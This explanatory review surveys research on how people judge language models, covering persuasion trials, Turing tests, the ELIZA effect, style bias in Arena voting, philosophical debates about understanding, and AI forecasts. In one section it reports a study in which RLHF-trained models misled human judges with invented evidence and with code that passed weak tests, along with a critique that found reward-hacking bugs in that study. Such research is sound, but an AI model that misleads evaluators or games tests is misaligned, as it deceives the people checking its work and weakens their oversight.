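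In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The reported "more than 3x" is the ratio of these increases, not of total donations. This ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

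When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect an effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original chat.

The setting also suited the AI. The human persuaders were strangers typing to paid volunteers, so the canvassers among them couldn't use their voice or presence. Human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better.

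### Seeming human and being persuasive

The AI's advantage came largely from the speed and length of its replies. It sent an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

With that restriction, participants rated the AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness, but its effect on their opinions fell by 4.2 points. The researchers never told participants whether their partner was a person, and the AI did not need to hide that it was an AI in order to persuade them. Jones and Bergen's limit of 300 characters allows about 50 words of English, close to the length at which the AI lost its lead over the debaters. A model can therefore do well in one kind of trial by behaving in a way that would hurt it in the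 other.

A Turing test measures how well a model's conversation, under a given prompt, fits what a particular group of judges expects from people. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinions and donations, which don't depend on whether anyone can recognize a machine. Their results are better evidence of how a model can affect its audience, but little evidence of whether its arguments are sound. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

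## Experiments on how people judge a model's ability

People who use a language model have to guess what it can do from the few answers they have seen. Experiments suggest that they guess much as they would about a person. They expect a model that answers one question well to answer similar questions well, and they take length and confidence as signs of knowledge. Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about people than about current models. Programming mistakes may have produced one of the best-known results.

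### The ELIZA effect

ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen included in their Turing tests, imitated a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum programmed it to match patterns in the user's message and fill in scripted replies. A rule might turn "I am worried about my brother" into "How long have you been worried about your brother?", although the program has no information about what a brother is. Users still credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy, as Capraro (2026) recounts in *LLMorphism*, an essay on how people compare minds with language models. This tendency is now known as the ELIZA effect.

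Capraro's explanation is that for most of history only people could produce open-ended language that fitted the situation, so fluent replies were a reliable sign of a mind. He also cites research from before language models in which people applied social rules to computers even though they knew the computers were machines. The ELIZA effect therefore doesn't require anyone to mistake the program for a person, and most of Jones and Bergen's judges did not make that mistake.

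The early reports of people's reactions to ELIZA are anecdotal, so they don't show how common the effect was or what people expected the program to be able to do. Later researchers measured such expectations directly.

### From one answer to the next

If someone answers a college physics question correctly, we can reasonably assume that they can do elementary arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks that included law, economics and logic puzzles.

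For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but the changes they did make were predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small and older language model, on the responses. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified the pair that had 81% of the time. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to an easy question about colours would do little to raise people's confidence that a hard chemistry question would be answered correctly, but that a wrong answer would lower it.

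These inferences fail when a model's abilities are uneven. Llama-2 70B worked out which position a soccer player called Claire would have after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate Alice. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

A more capable model can be less useful if people give it the wrong jobs. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who recognizes the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. They might reasonably assume that the second model can do all three subjects. If they give it equal numbers of questions on each subject, a third of its answers will be wrong.

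It is less clear that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched the expectations that BERT predicted people would have:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the predicted expectation of success, and α sets the penalty for misplaced confidence. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if they were 99% sure of the answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392.

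Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But when α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong, and the scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca both imply that people would give the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The two scores differ by 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, which is weak evidence that people misjudge GPT-4 more than Alpaca. The evidence that people generalize consistently is much stronger because it comes from their own responses. All the questions had a single correct answer that software could check, so the results apply to essays or large programs only by analogy.

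### Longer explanations and trust

Users usually see an explanation along with a model's answer, which might help them decide whether to believe the answer. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which the participants couldn't see.

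After reading the models' ordinary explanations, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, their estimate was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

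In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% on the measure above with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses. A person who can explain an answer in detail probably knows something about the subject, but a language model can write a long explanation whether or not its answer is right.

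Confident wording also raised trust, which can be useful if the model sounds confident only when its answer is likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data, keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so the finding still needs a direct test.

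However, better estimates did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. After seeing the model's answer, they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

The study probably exaggerates how much people overrate models in daily use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to better results would start with higher estimates. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities distinguished them much better on the same questions. The finding applies most directly to explanatory prose, because nobody in the experiment judged code.

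### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller, freely available models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, with up to 150 million tokens of training text. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

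The researchers were also impressed at first, but tests of specific abilities gave a different result. The table shows how two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model scored on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning | Smaller LLaMA (7B) | Larger LLaMA (13B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

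Training on general conversations made the models worse at factual questions and did not improve their results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Training on narrowly relevant examples did help, so a model can learn more than style from another model's answers if they cover the task being tested.

The copies learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83% of the time. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, a copy gave an overview, four bullet points and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the researchers found its answer completely inaccurate.

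The crowd workers may have judged the answers in front of them correctly. A copy could write a good birthday message, for example, without much factual knowledge. But such ratings don't show that the copies matched ChatGPT in general. There is also evidence that judges are worryingly lenient towards factual errors. Wu and Aji found this in *Style Over Substance*, where they had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers.

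Gudibande and colleagues removed coding requests from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so their evidence that style impresses readers is about prose.

### How voting sites correct for style

In 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked close to the top three on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, notes that few people would have expected this on a test of peak ability. Its writer read examples of the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini used a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

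LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for length and formatting in August 2024. The usual ranking formula is the same as a reward model's, with a strength s for each model in place of a score for each answer. The correction adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w·d))

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and w measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. In practice, each feature has its own term. Software can estimate w because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, w is positive.

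Suppose model A's strength is 0.2 lower than model B's, but A's longer answers add 0.4. A will win 55% of the votes and rank above B. Without the length advantage, A would win only 45%, so the corrected ranking puts B first.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that style had a strong effect and that correcting for it changed the ranking. It presents the correction as an answer to why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude so low. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version of the correction that also accounts for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

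These corrections can remove too much or too little. Arena warns that the analysis is observational, and that positive answers may also tend to be better. A longer answer may also win because it covers something the shorter one left out. Correcting for formatting also can't make up for errors that voters never noticed. Someone who asks for code can run it before voting, but checking a page of factual claims takes much longer.

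Votes reflect quality as well as style. In an early analysis of more than 240,000 votes, the site's creators found that ordinary users agreed well with expert raters.

### Training for approval

If people reward answers that merely look right, training on their approval could teach models to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method behind InstructGPT, to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve difficult programming problems. People then judged each model's answers from before and after training.

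Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
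| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The question-answering models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while those written before training typically failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests. The students took slightly longer over these programs, so they weren't simply being careless.

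Wen and colleagues trained the programming model by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, rather than by using human approval. This imitated students in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The people who then judged the model also had weak tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

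The results for all three versions are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

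The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary approval training does. The students' mistakes still show that ten minutes and a few simple tests are a weak check on difficult code, because the students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, whatever made those programs so hard to judge.

### Does human-like wording mislead the public?

Critics of AI journalism often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", because such words might lead readers to overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Americans answered questions on the same AI topics before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and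 others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis includes 815 people who passed a reading test.

The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how much each group's views had changed. Bayes factors measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or small. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. The remaining measure, whether people expected AI to match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, showed weak evidence of an effect, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

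The survey could detect a change. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning about the dangers of AI, and became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI products overall.

One reading session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language. The participants gave their views on jobs, control and responsibility, but didn't predict which questions a model would get right. The experiment tested the effect of other people's descriptions of AI, whereas the ELIZA effect comes from a program's own replies. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) list 17 human-like behaviours in ChatGPT's output, including expressions of empathy and enthusiasm, but they did not measure how these behaviours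 affect users' estimates of its ability.

### Underrating models and learning from experience

People also expect too little of models. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. BERT's predictions in Vafa and colleagues' study suggest that people react more strongly to a model's failure than to its success, which can also lead them to underrate it. For example, someone who sees a model miscount the letters in a word may wrongly conclude that it can't write a working program. Readers also tend to rate a story lower when they think a machine wrote it.

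Experience doesn't always correct these mistakes. The frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study could recognize machine-written articles, but the developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. Feedback may explain the difference. People who use ChatGPT every day read a lot of text that they know it wrote, but a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it.

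## What human-like output can and cannot prove

A good answer is evidence of an ability only if the answer is more likely with the ability than without it. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments therefore deserved less trust than people gave them. But some philosophers and psychologists think that critics of AI make the opposite mistake and dismiss abilities that models have.

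### How far one answer should move us

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that someone has an ability:

odds after = odds before × P(output | ability) / P(output | no ability)

Suppose a trainee engineer hands in a clear explanation of why a bridge design is unsafe, and we want to know whether she can analyse structures. Using invented numbers, we start with a 50% chance that she can. If trainees with the ability write such an explanation 90% of the time and those without it 5% of the time, the explanation is 18 times as likely if she has the ability, and the chance that she has it rises to 95%.

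Now suppose a language model writes the same explanation. It would do so 90% of the time if it had the ability and 60% of the time if it didn't, because it was trained on many explanations of unsafe bridges. The ratio is only 1.5, so the chance that the model has the ability rises to 60%. The text is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of the false-positive rate, the chance of a good answer without the ability.

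Bad answers can be weak evidence too. In the last row of the table, the model has to use an awkward format that often makes it answer badly whether or not it has the ability.

| Writer | Good answer with ability | Good answer without | Chance of ability after a good answer | Chance after a bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Model | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
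| Model, awkward format | 50% | 35% | 59% | 43% |

More answers don't necessarily help. Ten good explanations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance to 98% if they were independent. But if one shortcut lets the model write all ten, the last nine add almost no evidence.

Until machines could converse fluently, treating fluent conversation as a sign of thought almost never produced a false positive. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount that Descartes believed the only reliable outward sign of thought was the appropriate use of words in endlessly varied circumstances, and that no machine could manage it. Most of the arguments below are about how often this test gives false positives for language models.

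### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds a conversation that starts with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line, and so on.

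Block imagines a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who saw only the moves would think he was a genius. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

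The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimated that it would need 10^1500 conversations. He replied that it only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, finds that even if judges stick mostly to 10,000 common words, they could type about 10^367 different things in a single turn. He puts the whole table at about 10^17,500 entries. (His own figures multiply out to nearer 10^18,350, but neither would fit in the universe.)

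McDermott's more interesting reply is that programmers wouldn't have to write the table by hand. If a computer program could model a human mind, which he thinks nobody can yet rule out, then software could convert that program into a table automatically. The table would be a faster but much larger version of the same program, and it would no longer be obvious that the table lacks the program's intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to look inside it.

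Block seems right that output can't logically prove how a system works. But this is a poor reason to doubt any actual language model. A model with a trillion parameters is far too small to store a list of 10^1500 conversations, so when it replies sensibly to something nobody has said before, it must be using something more general than a list. Block also accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. It remains unclear how general a language model's methods are, and this may differ from task to task.

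### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrate the argument with a hyper-intelligent octopus that observes the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the people. The octopus can chat plausibly, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe.

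The argument in *Climbing towards NLU* covers less than people often assume, because the paper uses "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text. The models of late 2026 have also been trained on human preferences and on tasks where software runs their code. A failed test gives information about what a program does, as well as how programs usually look. Bender and Koller could answer that learning from test results is still far from knowing what a speaker intends.

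Other theories of meaning are more compatible with the idea that a system can learn meaning from text alone. Distributional semantics holds that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. Another theory says the meaning of "dog" lies partly in the inferences the word supports, for example that a dog is an animal. Freire and colleagues doubt that this second theory fits language models, because their processing doesn't resemble the kind the theory describes.

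There is also experimental evidence that predicting text can teach a model about what the text describes. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that training had produced a representation of the board inside the model. Altering this representation changed the model's moves, so the model was using it. Othello is an unusually easy case because the moves completely determine the position, whereas newspaper reports of a war never completely determine what happened.

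The octopus thought experiment still helps show which outputs are the strongest evidence of understanding. The octopus would probably manage polite conversation whether or not it understood anything, so such conversation is weak evidence. Good advice about an object that nobody has described before would be much stronger evidence.

### Fluency and thought

Capraro cites work by Mahowald and colleagues (2024) that separates two language skills. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to produce grammatical, coherent text. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of the situation and of other people. A cake recipe can be perfectly grammatical and still have the eggs added after baking, which is a failure of functional competence. Language models are remarkably strong at the formal kind and more limited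 at the functional kind.

A language model can be much better at writing than at programming, as GPT-3 was. In 2020 readers could barely tell its news articles from real ones, yet it solved none of the HumanEval programming problems. A reader who judged it by its prose would have badly overestimated its ability to program.

The distinction doesn't show that models will stay limited. Mahowald and colleagues argue that functional performance often needs more than next-word prediction, such as specialized fine-tuning or connections to other software. Developers now supply both, so on this account we would expect reasoning to have improved since 2020, although the prose can look much the same as before.

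Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a human-like mind behind language that doesn't provide enough evidence of one. Seeing faces in clouds is ordinary pareidolia. The ELIZA effect would be an example of the linguistic kind.

Naming the impression doesn't settle whether it is wrong, since people also see faces that are really there. Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions of mental abilities to machines may be correct. But if they are right about the cause, the text produces the feeling of talking to someone, so treating that feeling as additional evidence counts the text twice.

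Capraro worries about the reverse inference, that because models talk like us, we must think like models. He calls this "LLMorphism" and says nobody yet has direct evidence of how common it is.

### Correct definitions and wrong use

Examiners face the same problem of inference when they ask a student a few questions and draw conclusions about everything they didn't ask. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this usually works for people because they misunderstand concepts in relatively few, predictable ways, which good exams cover. For example, a student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

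To make this precise, let f be a way of understanding a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. Let f* be the correct way and H the set of ways found among people. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is just large enough that

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

If a test is designed so that no human misunderstanding of a concept would produce all the right answers, a person who gets every question right must understand the concept. A system that misunderstands the concept in ways people don't could also answer every question correctly, yet still go wrong elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this "potemkin understanding," after the fake villages.

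"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% when they had to edit one. They were wrong about whether an example was valid about 28% of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

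In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to complete a poem that used it, and then correctly said that the word it had supplied didn't rhyme. A person might also have been unable to think of a rhyme, but probably wouldn't have offered that word as one.

The researchers also asked models to write an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. Based on a conversion of the published scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where models wrote, answered and graded their own questions, so the results don't show that reasoning solves the problem.

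The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people, because the researchers never gave people the same tasks. They looked at examples of the models' failures and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail that way. Tests of definitions are also easy to pass by rote, and Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has used it a few times. They therefore tried requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well before crediting it with understanding, but its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

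All seven models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in late 2026, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions will probably score about 95% on other questions from the same exam, but an exam that predicts how well people do a job may not predict how well a model does it.

### Uneven ability

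Exams also depend on the fact that people who have one ability usually have certain others. Nearly everyone who can do calculus can add, because schools teach addition first. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) lists machines that didn't fit this pattern. Some solved college-level mathematics but failed at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. A question-answering system that had beaten world-class trivia players placed Toronto in the United States.

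People often call this unevenness jaggedness. Models' abilities are uneven only by comparison with what people expect, since tasks don't have one order of difficulty for every kind of system. Human abilities might look very uneven to someone who designs calculators, because most people can recognize a friend across a crowded room but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

The pattern has continued since these early examples. The models METR tested in November 2026 did much better at long programming tasks than at designing useful evaluations.

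### Dismissing a real ability

Firestone is mainly concerned about people who treat a machine's strange failures as proof that it lacks an ability. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence, which may not show in its performance. For example, babies seem to know something about gravity, because when psychologists show them an object that appears to float without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

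Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes one way people can underrate language models, which is to overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test grammar by asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by measuring which one the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the probabilities often revealed more sensitivity to grammar than the models' answers did, because answering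 a question about grammar takes an additional skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about false-belief tests, which ask what someone will expect if they don't know that the facts have changed. A model that hasn't learned to answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending.

Testing people and machines under unequal conditions can produce a false difference between them. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in heavily nested sentences. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

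The amount of computation a model uses can also change its answer. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to fit glow sticks into jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal processing, but "glow sticks" after more steps.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing an ability because the model doesn't exercise it the way humans do. A system with a general method of addition can add, even if no person has ever used that method. A system that looks up memorized sums can't add, since it would fail on any sum it hadn't stored. Block would probably agree. He called it human chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently, and he objected to his look-up machine because of the particular way it worked.

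Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated view of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that it happens when researchers expect near-perfect grammar from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips. METR's review of code shows that human work can fall short too, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

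Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. The danger is that someone can explain away any failure by imagining conditions more ideal than those in the test. An excuse should count only if removing the supposed obstacle improves the result, as it did with Lampinen's examples and the extra processing steps. Even then, someone who needs a job done today may care more about performance than competence.

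### Does working code escape the problem?

A user can benefit from a working program without inferring anything about the system that wrote it. Even Block's look-up machine would be useful if it printed working programs.

Working code is also better evidence of ability than good prose. Most programs that look plausible are wrong, and looking professional doesn't make them work. For a difficult new problem, the false-positive rate might return to about 5%, as it was for the human trainee. But a working solution supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that the model can solve well-specified problems of this kind.

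Passing tests is even weaker evidence if the solution was in the training data, or if a program can pass them without working. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test programs, but their argument about exams also applies to software tests, because programmers write tests with human mistakes in mind. Suppose two tests check that a function returns the right date for Easter in 2024 and 2025. A person who passes both has probably written a general method. A model trained to pass tests might store the two dates and return nonsense for 2026. Few programmers would think to test for this, because they wouldn't write the function that way themselves.

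We also can't use results to judge qualities that nobody measured. The maintainers in METR's review rejected many patches that had passed the tests. A program that does exactly what was requested gives no evidence of whether the model would have recognized that the request was a bad idea.

Some prose, like code, can be judged by what it does, regardless of who or what wrote it. A joke works if it makes people laugh, and a charity appeal works if it raises more money. But an explanation of why a bridge is unsafe can convince its reader and still be wrong, so someone has to check the bridge.

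### Tests that narrow the doubt

A system is unlikely to pass a good test of an ability without having that ability. New problems, like those in programming contests, rule out memorized solutions but may still closely resemble hundreds of old problems.

Altering familiar problems tests this more directly. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) describes competence at a task as performance that depends only on the relevant properties of the problem. By this definition, renaming Claire to Alice in the puzzle about her position on the soccer field shouldn't affect whether a competent model gets it right, but changing the swaps should change its answer. Llama-2 70B solved the puzzle with Claire but failed with Alice, which suggests that it had no reliable method for such puzzles.

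Suppose a model with a general method would solve 90% of both original and altered puzzles, while one that relies on memory would solve 90% of the originals and 30% of the altered ones. Solving an original puzzle would give no evidence about which kind of model we have. Each success on an altered puzzle would multiply the odds in favor of a general method by 3, so four independent successes would take even odds to 81 to 1.

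Altering a test can accidentally change which ability it measures. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. Researchers could test this explanation by doing the counting for the models and seeing whether their performance recovers.

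People should also take the altered tests, under conditions as similar as possible. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each. Mancoridis and colleagues' study would have been much more convincing if a group of people had also defined the same concepts and then tried to use them.

Researchers can also wait for outcomes that matter outside the test, such as whether a repaired program still works after a month of use. Sounding competent is not enough to produce that outcome. But it takes time to observe, and it may depend as much on the people who checked the work as on the model.

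The most direct approach is to examine a model's internal mechanisms, which can reveal abilities that don't show in its answers. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A network could already contain a general method and still do badly on new sums, because memorized answers interfered with that method. Its test scores improved after further training removed the memorized answers.

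Inspecting a model's internals can also mislead. Researchers may find information that has little effect on what the model does, or see a familiar human strategy in a pattern that works differently. They get much stronger evidence by changing the supposed mechanism and observing the effect on the output, as Li and colleagues did with a model's representation of the Othello board, than by only finding the mechanism. Outsiders can't run this test on many leading models because the developers keep the parameters private, so they can only study the output.

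## Forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts recorded in advance help show how far people expected the rise in programming ability, which is hard to judge in hindsight. Most forecasters whose predictions can be scored as of late 2026 expected programming to improve more slowly than it did, but in one well-known scenario, models could by now handle far longer tasks than they actually can. Writing has no comparable record of forecasts, partly because it is hard to say what result would confirm a prediction about writing.

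### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It mainly asks them to estimate when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the questions have stayed nearly identical, so the dates from different years are comparable.

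In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. The date barely moved in the 2022 survey, to 2059, but fell to 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a date of 2042 for the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so well-judged forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. The last two surveys both moved the date clearly earlier, which suggests that the researchers had been too cautious, though two moves are limited evidence.

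The dates themselves deserve little trust. In the latest survey, the 50% date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be so far apart, and the survey's organisers don't know why either. The gap is about three times the total shift in the main forecast since 2016. The survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its sample.

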